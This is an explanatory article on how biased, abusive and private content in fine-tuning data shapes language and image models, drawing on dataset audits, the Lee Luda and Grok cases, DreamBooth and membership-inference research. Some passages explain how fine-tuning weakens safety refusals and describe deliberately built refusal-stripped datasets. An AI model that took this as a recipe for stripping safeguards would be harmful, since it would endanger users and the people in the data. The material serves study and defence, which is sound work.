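# Safety risks from fine-tuning data: how biased, inappropriate and private content changes what AI models do

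## What is fine-tuning, and how does the content of a dataset get into a model?

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained AI model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a language model on its clinical notes so that the model drafts new ones in the hospital's style. A hobbyist might fine-tune an image generator on twenty photographs of a friend. People fine-tune models because it costs far less than training one from scratch, and because a few hundred or a few thousand examples are often enough.

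Those examples usually come from records made for another purpose, and they may contain prejudice, abuse or a stranger's medical history. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks, describes how bad data can corrupt a model and how a vulnerable model can expose the private data it was trained on.

### Weights, and the stages that set them

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Numbers called weights determine how the calculation goes, and training means adjusting them. A mid-sized model has billions of weights, mostly in large grids called matrices. None of them looks like a sentence or a rule, and a model's ability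 to finish "The capital of France is" depends on the values of many weights at once.

Most companies keep their training data secret, so the clearest example is Olmo 3, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI published the data from every training stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. Two shorter stages follow, one with a lot of mathematics and programming data and the other with many long documents. After these stages, the model can continue text fluently but is a poor assistant.

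The developers then train the model how to behave. For the version of Olmo 3 meant for ordinary chat, they first used 2,152,112 prompts paired with answers to imitate. They then used 259,922 prompts that each had a better and a worse answer, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably, is part of this process. About 110,000 of the 2.15 million imitation prompts, or 5%, came from safety datasets.

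Safety data consists largely of harmful requests paired with refusals, plus harmless requests paired with real answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a recipe in which the model being trained writes its own candidate answers to both kinds of request, along with one refusal that a system instruction makes it give.

Then somebody else downloads the model, or rents access to it, and fine-tunes it on their own data. Here, "base model" means the model just before that step, whether or not it had safety training. (Olmo's developers use "Base" more narrowly, for the model before any assistant training.) The customer's fine-tuning is the same operation as the developer's imitation stage, but with different data. A learned refusal isn't stored in a protected part of the weights, so more training can change it.

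### The loss, and one update

Each training example consists of a prompt x and a target text y, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The software runs the model on the prompt and checks how much probability it gave to each target token in turn. The loss is the negative logarithm of those probabilities, added up:

L = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss is zero if the model gives every target token a probability of 1, and it rises as the model gives the targets lower probabilities. The formula has no term for whether a target is true, fair or private, so training treats whatever the dataset contains as the correct answer.

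The software then works out the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight went up slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × (gradient for that weight)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A model computes a raw score for each word and converts the scores into probabilities. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) show in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* that, for a single word, the gradient with respect to the scores is the model's prediction minus the target. The step therefore lowers the scores of words to which the model gave too much probability and raises the score of the target word.

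Take a dataset that contains the sentence "The best engineers are men." Suppose that after the first four words the model considers only three endings, "men" at 0.40, "women" at 0.40 and "curious" at 0.20. The target is 1 for "men" and 0 for the others, so prediction minus target is −0.60, +0.40 and +0.20. With η at 0.5, and pretending that training adjusts the scores directly, the score for "men" rises by 0.30, while "women" falls by 0.20 and "curious" by 0.10. Converting back into probabilities puts "men" at 0.52. Repeating the sentence gives this:

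| Updates so far | "men" | "women" | "curious" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The model initially gave "men" and "women" equal probability, and five repetitions made "men" more than five times as likely as "women". No example mentioned women. The probability of "women" fell only because probabilities must add up to one. The steps also shrink as the prediction nears the target, so the first few repetitions cause most of the change.

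Unlike the toy model, a real model computes the scores for all sentences from the same weights, so an update on one sentence changes the predictions for others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out the standard approximation, in which the effect of one example on another prompt is the same error signal multiplied by a term for how strongly the two prompts are linked. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes that term as a similarity measured in the model's own gradients, and finds it fairly stable over training. If the link between "The best engineers are" and "The best surgeons are" were 0.5, with the same starting probabilities, the first update on the engineers sentence would also raise the probability of "men" for surgeons from 0.40 to 0.46, even though the dataset contains nothing about surgeons.

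Steps in real fine-tuning are much smaller than those in the toy example. Huang, Chen and Dong, for instance, used a learning rate of 0.0000005 in their safety experiments, though each step changed billions of weights at once.

An image generator trains on captioned pictures. The software adds random noise to a picture, the model uses the caption to help predict the added noise, and the loss measures how wrong the prediction is. Fine-tuning continues this training on a new set of pictures. DreamBooth, for example, teaches a generator one particular person or object from a few photographs.

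### LoRA

Adjusting billions of weights takes expensive hardware, and every fine-tuned copy is as large as the original. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids both problems. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left the original weight matrix W₀ frozen and trained a small correction beside it, so that the layer uses

W = W₀ + BA

where B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. The width they share is the rank.

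In the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, each attention matrix (a part of a layer that relates words to one another) is 4,096 by 4,096 and holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Each holds 32,768 numbers, for a total of 65,536, or one trained number for every 256 frozen ones. Doing this for all four attention matrices in all 32 layers would require training about 8.4 million numbers, roughly 0.1% of the model. B starts at zero, so the correction does nothing until training begins. After training, the software can add BA to W₀, or keep it as a separate file and swap it for another.

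A rank-4 version of this method shrank the file for each adapted copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. *S-LoRA* (2023) put the number of such add-ons for language models and image generators in the hundreds of thousands. They are also used in sensitive settings. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) used rank 8 on a 13-billion-weight model, training under 1% of the weights.

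LoRA uses the same loss and targets as full fine-tuning, so the small file it produces is not a safety feature. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the four model families they tried, which is why people use it. If it learns the wanted patterns in a dataset that well, there is no obvious reason it would miss the unwanted ones. LoRA mostly changes who can fine-tune a model and how easily the result can be shared.

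### Biased, inappropriate and private content

Biased content treats groups of people differently, or associates them with traits, without good reason. An example is a file of past hiring decisions in which recruiters marked down applicants with foreign-sounding names. Biased content is hard to find because the bias can appear only across the whole collection. If ten thousand job references all call the engineer "he", they are biased as a set, even though there may be no single sentence that anyone would object to.

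Inappropriate content is material that the finished model should not produce for its users, such as a support log in which a customer and an agent trade slurs. The usual categories are hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material, all of which Huang, Chen and Dong covered in their instructions to the model that graded their outputs. What counts as inappropriate depends heavily on context, so a medical publisher and a children's homework app would exclude different material.

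Private content contains personal information, which is data that identifies a person, such as a name, an address, a medical record or a face. The standard example is a hospital discharge letter with the patient's name and diagnosis. Such a letter may be accurate, polite and appropriate to keep in the hospital's files. It becomes a problem only if the model reveals it, or some trace of it, to someone with no right to it.

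The categories overlap, of course. One set of police interview notes could belong to all of them.

### Copying, generalising and losing

The simplest way for content to affect a model is for the model to copy it. Training raises the probability of particular words in a particular order, which makes the model more likely to produce them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, saw a crude form of this when they fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 3,600 examples about fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test then gave the description and offered four names. The model scored near zero, well below chance, because it always preferred the wrong names that had appeared as targets in training, regardless of the description. Copying is the main worry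 with private content, because repeating a private detail correctly even once can cause harm.

A model can also generalise from its examples and produce things that were never in the dataset, as with the surgeons in the toy example. How far this goes is hard to predict. Lampinen and colleagues also trained a model on 2,200 short documents about an invented world of 110 categories of animals and objects, using nonsense words throughout so that the model could not rely on its earlier training. This time the fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversed facts, perhaps because other facts in the documents supported the same conclusion. Conclusions about a category that the documents had barely mentioned remained very hard for it. On this evidence, a pattern that many documents support in different ways spreads further than an isolated statement. Bias tends to take the form of such a pattern,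 which makes it more likely to spread. Sometimes the spread is much wider than expected, as in emergent misalignment, where a narrow set of bad examples produces harmful behaviour on unrelated topics.

The last possibility is that the model loses something it learned earlier, which can happen even when the new content is unobjectionable. The same weights produce both old and new behaviour, so changing them to teach the new can damage the old. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) tested five language models with different amounts of fine-tuning data. Scores improved up to 240 examples, but beyond that more data often made them markedly worse. The exact number surely depends on the set-up, and a falling score does not by itself prove forgetting. Huang, Chen and Dong review earlier studies in which refusals also weakened after fine-tuning on small amounts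 of harmful data, and even after fine-tuning on benign data.

Models may not lose their safety training entirely. In their own experiments, the three researchers first trained models to give safer answers, then trained them the other way until the share of safe answers was within half a percentage point of its starting value. The safety training no longer showed in the models' behaviour, but when they were trained on the safety data again they improved faster than they had the first time, so some trace must have survived in the weights.

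These routes need different remedies. Removing names from a dataset stops a model from copying them, but it does not correct a prejudice that runs through all the records, or stop fine-tuning from weakening the model's refusals even when the data is clean.

### Prompts and databases

Unlike fine-tuning, pasting a document into a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the model uses the document only in that conversation. Models are still good at picking up patterns from a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. In the simplified setting it analyses, running a model with examples in the prompt is mathematically equivalent to running it without them but with a small low-rank change to some of its weights. This change somewhat resembles a LoRA add-on, but it is never stored and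 lasts only as long as the prompt is in use.

The same data also gives different results depending on whether a model is fine-tuned on it or reads it in the prompt. When Lampinen's group put the entire celebrity dataset into the prompt, the model got nearly all of the reversed questions right, whereas the fine-tuned version had got nearly all of them wrong.

A searchable database works much like a prompt. Software looks up relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. Ettinger and colleagues tested Olmo 3 on factual questions both with search tools and without them, when the model had only the knowledge in its weights. The difference matters for private data because an administrator can delete a record from a database or restrict who can look it up. Deleting a record from a fine-tuning dataset after training does not change the weights, and everyone who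 queries the model queries the same weights. Material in a prompt can still leak, but only to people who can see that conversation or its logs.

Content from a prompt can still end up in a model's weights, for example when a company saves its users' prompts and later trains on them. It can now also get there without training. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had four frontier models directly edit the weights of weaker ones, using a set of examples. In most runs, the editing model measured the internal shift that the examples cause when they are in a prompt, then wrote that shift permanently into the weights. Across six tasks, the edited models were as accurate as models fine-tuned on the same examples, including with LoRA, but they handled changes in wording less well.

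## What problem content do fine-tuning datasets contain, and how does it get there?

The main sources of fine-tuning data are chat logs, company or hospital records, workers' ratings of a model's answers, scraped web pages, text written by another model, and image collections. Logs and records are full of personal information. Collections of ratings contain a lot of abuse, often because somebody asked workers to provoke it. Web scrapes contain personal information, abuse and bias. Text from a biased model can pass on the bias even when no sentence looks biased.

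Most attempts to count this material have looked at pre-training data. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), for instance, reports widespread harmful content in Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, three huge collections of web pages. Audits of fine-tuning data are rarer and cover much smaller samples.

### Chat logs and records

Two public collections show some of what people type into chatbots. WildChat holds a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from people who got free access in return for sharing their chats. ShareGPT holds conversations that users chose to post. Developers have used both for fine-tuning, and ShareGPT supplied the training data for Vicuna, an early open chatbot.

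Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, ran a commercial detector of personal information over samples of both datasets. The main sample was 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, with at most one from any IP address. The detector flagged something in over 70% of the queries, even though WildChat's curators had already run the data through a clean-up tool.

That figure probably overstates the problem. Most of the flagged items were names of people and organisations, and many WildChat users were writing fiction, so some of the people named don't exist. The detector also mistook bits of program code for web addresses. But when the researchers checked the rarer categories by hand, such as email and home addresses, almost all the labels were correct, and many of the items belonged to real people. They also found a real passport number. The strings marked as international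 bank account numbers were all mislabelled, but most were access keys for software services, which are just as unwise to publish.

The detector also missed private information that didn't include a name, such as a user asking how much cannabis to put in a drink. The researchers therefore used GPT-4 to label sensitive topics, and found by hand-checking that its average accuracy was 87%. Almost 15% of queries mentioned a sensitive topic such as drug use or sexual preferences, and about 4% of conversations concerned healthcare.

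Much of this material enters the datasets because people paste whole documents into a chatbot for help with a task. The detector found personal information in 48% of translation requests. Other users pasted work emails, or asked for help with a reference for a named student. The people in those documents may never have used a chatbot. If the operator later trains on its logs, the training data will include their details too.

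These percentages don't directly apply to other companies' logs. WildChat required no account, and Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that it attracted people who wanted to do things that might have got them banned elsewhere.

Workplace and medical records are harder to study because their owners usually can't publish them. A clinical note is about an identifiable patient, so the patient's privacy depends almost entirely on how well the hospital removes identifying details. WildChat's rule-based clean-up tool often missed details that were badly formatted, and a similar tool could have the same problem with hurried clinical notes, which are often badly formatted. Records of past decisions can also carry the bias of the people who made those decisions.

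### Ratings and text written by models

The best-studied fine-tuning set of human ratings is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers have used to train more than 200 models. Workers chatted with a model and compared two possible replies. For the "helpful" part, about 73% of the data, they chose the more helpful reply. For the "harmless" part, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and then marked the more harmful reply. The less harmful reply went into the dataset as the preferred answer.

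*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) examined a random sample of 4,200 of these preferred "harmless" replies, a tenth of the total, and judged 43.7% to be harmful. In these, the model had answered the harmful request or insulted a minority group, and its reply was preferred only because the alternative was worse. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question. Only the remaining 11.8% refused the request or explained why it was harmful.

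The workers had followed their instructions, but a reply chosen only because it was less harmful than the other one becomes an example of a good reply in training. In the method that Chehbouni and colleagues followed, the model first learns to imitate the preferred replies, including those that are still harmful.

*SEAL* (2024) covers all 160,800 entries, including the helpful part, and gives much lower figures:

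| Kind of reply | Share of preferred replies | Share of rejected replies |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Breaks privacy | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Contains an insult | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Sexually explicit | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Overall, *SEAL* classes 94% of preferred replies as harmless. Some of the gap arises because the helpful part is mostly about topics like cooking and holidays. But if 43.7% of the roughly 42,000 preferred replies in the harmless part are harmful, they alone make up 11% of the whole collection, about twice the 6% that *SEAL* does not class as harmless. The rest of the gap presumably comes from different definitions, since Chehbouni and colleagues accepted a reply only if the model declined to go along with the provocation. Even on the lower count, about 2,100 preferred replies are discriminatory.

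The collection also has a bias that can't be seen in any single reply. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part, among the provocations, while "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpful part. A model trained on the collection therefore learns from data in which some groups are mentioned disproportionately in hostile conversations.

Models wrote all the replies in this dataset and in WildChat. A model fine-tuned on such text picks up the mistakes of the model that wrote it, along with its fluency.

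Some people also assemble bad datasets on purpose. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of "uncensored" models in cybercrime, describes a check in which GPT-4o judged 500 responses from each of ten fine-tuning datasets. It flagged an average of 376 responses in the two datasets labelled as toxic and 15 (3%) in seven ordinary ones. The makers of the tenth dataset had removed refusals, and GPT-4o flagged only 2 of its responses. It contained no refusals, compared with an average of 58 in the ordinary datasets. This is only one dataset, but a toxicity filter would have rated it cleaner than the other two kinds, even though people make such datasets to produce models that don't refuse.

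### Images

The best-known audit of images concerns pre-training data. LAION-5B is an index of some 5.8 billion images on the web, and Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of it. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse images. He compared the images' hashes, or digital fingerprints, with databases of known abuse material, then used similarity searches and classifiers to find further candidates. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the abuse images, and some of the material came from mainstream social media and popular adult video sites.

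404 Media's earlier coverage and its article *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned'* report that the search found 3,226 suspected instances, about one per 1.8 million images, and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION, the non-profit behind the index, took it down, then reissued it in 2024 without 2,236 suspect links. Anyone who fine-tunes a model trained on the old version still starts from weights learned from that data.

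The rate was much higher in NudeNet, a smaller collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train software to detect nudity. It is not pre-training or fine-tuning data for an image generator. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 known or suspected abuse images of minors in the collection, or about one in a thousand. The centre did not look for abuse images that were new to it, so the true number may be higher. The collection had been available for download since June 2019. Of 50 academic projects that the centre reviewed, 13 had used the collection and 29 had used a detector trained on it.

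Hobbyists' image sets are tiny by comparison, often a few dozen pictures, and the hobbyist chooses what goes in. Outsiders can audit little of this data, because many creators who share add-ons on sites such as Civitai don't disclose the images used to train them.

### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a company in Seoul, reused private messages to build the Korean chatbot Lee Luda, also written Iruda. It released the chatbot in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student, and more than 750,000 people used it within a month. In early January, users complained of racist, homophobic and ableist remarks from the chatbot. Scatter Lab withdrew it, and South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission began an investigation.

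The data came from two of the company's other apps, Text At and Science of Love, which had collected users' messages from the messaging service KakaoTalk. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, an English account of the commission's decision, says that Scatter Lab trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. The apps' terms mentioned "new service development", and the company treated logging in as consent. The commission decided that users could not have foreseen from those words that their messages would be used for a chatbot. The friends they were messaging had presumably not seen the terms.

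Scatter Lab also built a separate database of about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021) explains that its chatbot, Luda, answered by selecting a sentence from this database rather than writing one. Any name or address Luda gave out would therefore have come from a stored message that a real person had typed, so such a leak does not show that the model's weights had memorised anything.

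The hateful remarks are harder to attribute to either the database or the model. Their wording also came from the database, but the trained model had selected those sentences as suitable answers, so its weights played some part. The commission's eight findings all concerned privacy law and do not establish how large that part was.

Scatter Lab also leaked data directly, through the code-sharing site GitHub. From October 2019 to January 2021, it had a public page there where it posted its models together with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. The messages contained 22 first names, 34 locations, and people's genders and relationships.

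On 15 January 2021 Scatter Lab said it would discard both the database and the model. According to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, the company maintained that the model could not leak personal information because it had learned only conversation patterns from de-identified data, stored as numbers. But the commission had found names that had not been removed from the data. Storage as numbers is also little evidence that a model can't leak personal information, since every model stores what it has memorised as numbers. In April the commission fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $92,900.

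Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less data than 9.4 billion messages. But a company with the same logs today would probably fine-tune a model that writes its own replies, and in that case deleting a database would not be enough.

### The lawsuit against xAI

An anonymous woman sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in California on 26 August 2026, according to The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026). Images of her abuse as a child have circulated online for about two decades. She alleges that xAI's chatbot Grok used them to generate new abuse images of her, and that xAI trained Grok on such material. The claims are untested, and xAI did not respond to reporters' requests for comment.

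The complaint describes how abusive images that Grok generates could enter the data for fine-tuning a later version of Grok. According to Gizmodo's *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It*, the plaintiff says that xAI's policy makes public posts on the social network X, and everything Grok generates, eligible for training.

CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* traces the training claim partly to those terms of service. Permission to train on material does not prove that a company trained on it, and one passage of the complaint is conditional ("If such material entered training").

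The plaintiff's lawyers have a second kind of evidence. They told reporters that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had used image fingerprints to identify generated pictures of her on X, according to the Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*. This could show that Grok worked from real abuse images. Grok may have trained on them, or a user may have uploaded one and asked Grok to alter it, which would leave the weights unchanged. xAI's training records would be the most direct way to find out which happened.

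### What audits cannot show

Auditors need access to the data, so the counts above come mostly from published collections. Company chat logs, hospital notes and most private image sets are not public, and there is no good reason to assume they resemble WildChat or LAION-5B.

Finding something in a dataset also doesn't prove that it changed the model. The Stanford report on LAION-5B says that a generator may be able to combine what it has learned separately about children and about sexual activity, so its ability to produce abuse images doesn't prove that it learned from such images. The report still says that the material probably had some influence, and raises particular concern about repeated copies, which could reinforce the likeness of particular victims.

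Measuring an effect means training models on different versions of the data and comparing them. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models, which had little previous safety training, on the helpful part alone, on the full collection, and on a version without any prompt that contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim". They concluded that training on the collection can make models refuse harmless questions too often, and more so for some demographic groups than for others. This comparison is much better evidence of harm than a count, though removing those prompts also changed the dataset's size and subject matter. Training a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers would better isolate the effect of the content.

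## What happens when an image model is trained on personal photographs?

Fine-tuning an image generator on a few photographs of a person teaches it to draw that person in new scenes, which developers call personalisation. This kind of fine-tuning is unusual because the model is meant to reproduce the private content, in this case the person's face. A hospital, by contrast, wants its model to learn a style of writing without the patients' details.

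Privacy depends mostly on who trained the model, who has the model file and what they ask it to draw. The photographs only partly determine the images, because the base model fills in whatever they leave out.

### DreamBooth

The best-known method, *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), starts with three to five photographs of one subject, such as a particular dog. Every photograph gets the same caption, "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare string of characters that serves as the dog's name. After training, a user can type "a [V] dog in a bucket" and get a picture of that dog in a bucket.

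The name has to be rare because the model already associates ordinary words with other things. With a name like "special", training would first have to undo the old meaning. Random letters also work badly because the software tends to split them into single letters, which have strong associations too. The researchers instead looked for rare tokens in the model's vocabulary.

The class word, "dog", connects the new subject to what the model has already learned about dogs, so the model can draw views of the subject that were not in the training photographs. In one demonstration, it drew a cat from behind after training on four frontal photographs. When the researchers left out the class word in a test on five subjects, a score for likeness fell from 0.74 to 0.30. With the wrong class word, the score was 0.45, and calling a backpack a "can" sometimes produced cylindrical backpacks. A good part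 of any personalised picture therefore comes from what the base model learned about the class, which matters more when the class is "woman" than when it is "backpack".

The loss has two terms. In slightly simplified form, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives it as:

L = ‖ε − ε̂(z, "a [V] dog")‖² + λ ‖ε′ − ε̂(z′, "a dog")‖²

The first term is the usual loss for image generators, applied to the photographs of the dog. The symbol z is a photograph with random noise ε added, and ε̂ is the model's prediction of that noise.

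Without the second term, the model slowly loses the ability to draw other dogs, until a request for "a dog" returns something like the dog in the photographs. To prevent this, Ruiz and colleagues had the base model generate about 1,000 pictures of "a dog". In the formula, z′ is one of those pictures with noise ε′ added, and the model is also trained to keep predicting that noise correctly. The number λ sets how much the second term counts. They call this method prior preservation, because it preserves what the model had learned before.

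In a test on 15 subjects, fine-tuning Google's image generator Imagen without the second term produced pictures of random members of the class with a similarity of 0.66 to the training subject. Adding the term lowered this to 0.49. It also made pictures of the subject slightly more varied, while their likeness score fell from 0.71 to 0.68. The benefit seems worth the small loss of likeness, but the second term trains the model on its own pictures, including their faults. For photographs of a woman, the plain caption would be "a woman", and if the base model tends to draw women with few clothes on, the term helps preserve that tendency.

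All 30 subjects in the researchers' dataset were objects or pets, so these scores don't measure how well the method copies a human face. Face models have since become popular, which leaves little doubt that the method can copy faces.

### Textual inversion and LoRA

Textual inversion leaves all the model's weights unchanged. An image generator first turns each word of the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, added one made-up word and used three to five pictures to find the embedding that best reproduced them. The loss is essentially DreamBooth's first term, but training changes only the new word's embedding, so the model keeps its ability to generate other dogs.

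Textual inversion is limited because its new word can only produce things that the frozen model can already draw. Ruiz and colleagues, who invented DreamBooth, showed 72 people real photographs of a subject beside one picture from each method. The participants judged DreamBooth's picture the better likeness in 68% of comparisons and textual inversion's in 22%, and were undecided in the rest. Although Ruiz and colleagues were testing their own method, the result is what one would expect from how the two methods work.

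LoRA, the small add-on file described earlier, falls between the two. People often combine it with DreamBooth's captions.

| Method | What training changes | What a user can share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth in its original form | Most or all of the model's weights | A full-size model |
| LoRA | Small matrices beside the frozen weights | A small add-on file |
| Textual inversion | The embedding of one new word | A very small file of numbers |

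Anyone with the matching base model can use an add-on or an embedding to draw the person.

### Selfies and the Lensa app

Someone who trains a model on their own selfies has agreed to it and faces little privacy risk as long as they keep the model file to themselves, though the images it generates may still surprise them.

In late 2022 Lensa, an app from Prisma Labs, let people train an image model on their own photographs. Its Magic Avatars feature took 10 to 20 selfies and used Stable Diffusion to produce stylised portraits. It attracted 5.8 million users in its first week, according to *Misogynistic data sets and Magic Avatars* (2022), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

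Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist of Asian heritage, tried Lensa for MIT Technology Review that December. Of her 100 avatars, 16 were topless, and another 14 showed her in very revealing clothes and sexualised poses. Her white colleague got only a couple of nudes, while a colleague with Chinese heritage got results much like Heikkilä's. Other women had similar complaints, and Popular Science's *The good and the bad of Lensa’s AI portraits* notes that Prisma addressed the subject in its FAQ.

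The selfies seem to have contributed little to the avatars. Heikkilä did not recognise herself in them. They looked to her like generic Asian women from anime or video games, and she thought the model had picked up only her heritage. If so, the selfies mainly steered the model towards a group it already tended to sexualise. That tendency probably came from the base model's training data. Heikkilä had reported earlier that searching Stable Diffusion's training data for "Asian" returned almost exclusively pornography.

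The app also played a part. When Heikkilä told it that she was male, she got more realistic avatars, clothed and sometimes in a white coat, although some female nudes still appeared. Changing the setting doesn't change the selfies, so the photographs can't explain the difference. In a newsletter for MIT Technology Review (2022), she suggested that the male setting probably used different prompts. Stability AI told her that the original Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter, which Lensa did not appear to have used. Prisma denied deliberately adding any bias and blamed the unfiltered web data behind the model.

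The avatars of three colleagues are thin evidence, however. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) offers a better comparison because it involves no selfies. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded stand-alone models on the model-sharing site Civitai the one-word prompts "woman" and "man", with the same settings and starting noise. The women in the images were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. Two official versions of Stable Diffusion, from which most of the ten derive, showed the same bias more weakly. The test was small, but it shows that a model can produce this pattern without selfies, and it suggests that hobbyists' fine-tuning had made the bias worse.

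Sexual content in the selfies themselves can affect the avatars. Mishcon de Reya describes a test in which reporters from the news site TechCrunch gave Lensa pictures they had edited to make the subject look topless. Over 10% of the avatars were topless. Heikkilä's share was 16%, apparently from ordinary selfies. The tests involved different people, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other. Still, the base model's associations seem to have affected her avatars at least as much as the added nudity affected TechCrunch's.

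To separate the causes properly, Prisma could have run its male and female prompts on the base model with no selfies, and then on models trained on many different people.

### Other people and places in the photographs

When an image model is trained on personal photographs, the training loss covers the whole picture, including the background and any people in it. Ruiz and colleagues found that a DreamBooth model can produce near-copies of its training photographs, especially when the prompt resembles the original setting. Training for too long also made the model revert to the poses and views in the photographs. A model trained on selfies taken in someone's living room could therefore reproduce the room.

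The same could happen to bystanders. Training ties the rare name most strongly to whatever stays the same across the photographs, and a caption like "a [V] woman" doesn't specify which face it describes. A friend who appears in one of twenty pictures would probably have little effect, but a daughter who appears in fifteen might become part of what the model associates with the name. This is an inference from how the method works, since the DreamBooth experiments didn't include people. The risk is a good reason to crop other people out, because the person training the model can't consent for them.

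These details stay on the owner's computer as long as the file does. Once the owner shares the file, anyone who has it can generate as many pictures as they like, without the filters a commercial service would apply, and the owner can't get the copies back. Someone who has the weights can also test them to find out which photographs the model was trained on.

### Detecting a face in the training data

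Such a test, called membership inference, is meant to determine whether a given item was in the training set. It adds little for a model of one named person, because the name already indicates whose photos were used. It matters more for models trained on photos of many people, such as a company's staff portraits, and for people who suspect that someone used their pictures without permission.

One way to test whether a model was trained on a particular photograph is to measure the model's loss on it. Training lowers the loss on the training pictures, so an unusually low loss suggests that the photograph was one of them. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) tried this on four models using human faces and medical images. In the best case, the test identified 100% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging only 0.01% of the others. It worked less well as the number of training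 pictures grew.

Personalised models have small training sets, which should make them easier targets for attacks that test whether a particular photograph was in the training data. *Privacy-Preserving Low-Rank Adaptation Against Membership Inference Attacks for Latent Diffusion Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues) reports that generators adapted with LoRA are vulnerable too. Another recent method, from *Noise as a Probe* (2026), starts the generator from noise that retains traces of the photograph in question. If the model was trained on that photograph, its output tends to look more like the original.

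A person checking whether a commercial service trained on their photographs usually can't measure the model's loss and has only prompts and the resulting images to work with. Holme, Storgaard and Bigdeli (2025) studied this case in *Membership Inference Attacks for Face Images Against Fine-Tuned Latent Diffusion Models*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 1,120 staff portraits from the website of the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) and used the model to generate 2,500 new portraits. They generated a second set with a model trained on staff photographs from Aalborg University. They then trained a separate classifier to tell the two generated sets apart and tested whether it could pick out the real photographs that had been used to train the DTU model.

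They measured the classifier's performance by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random training photograph a higher score than a random photograph from outside the training set. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| DTU training photographs against Aalborg staff | 0.86 |
| The same, after adding as many faces from another collection to the training set | 0.83 |
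| The same, with a visible DTU logo on the training photographs | 1.00 |
| The same, but with a classifier that learned from a model never trained on DTU photographs | 0.66 |
| DTU training photographs against other DTU staff | 0.53 |

The AUC of 0.86 overstates how much the model leaked. The classifier still scored 0.66 when its "DTU" examples came from a generator that had never trained on the DTU photographs. Holme and colleagues explain that the classifier had partly learned to recognise Aalborg's pictures, which inflated its scores.

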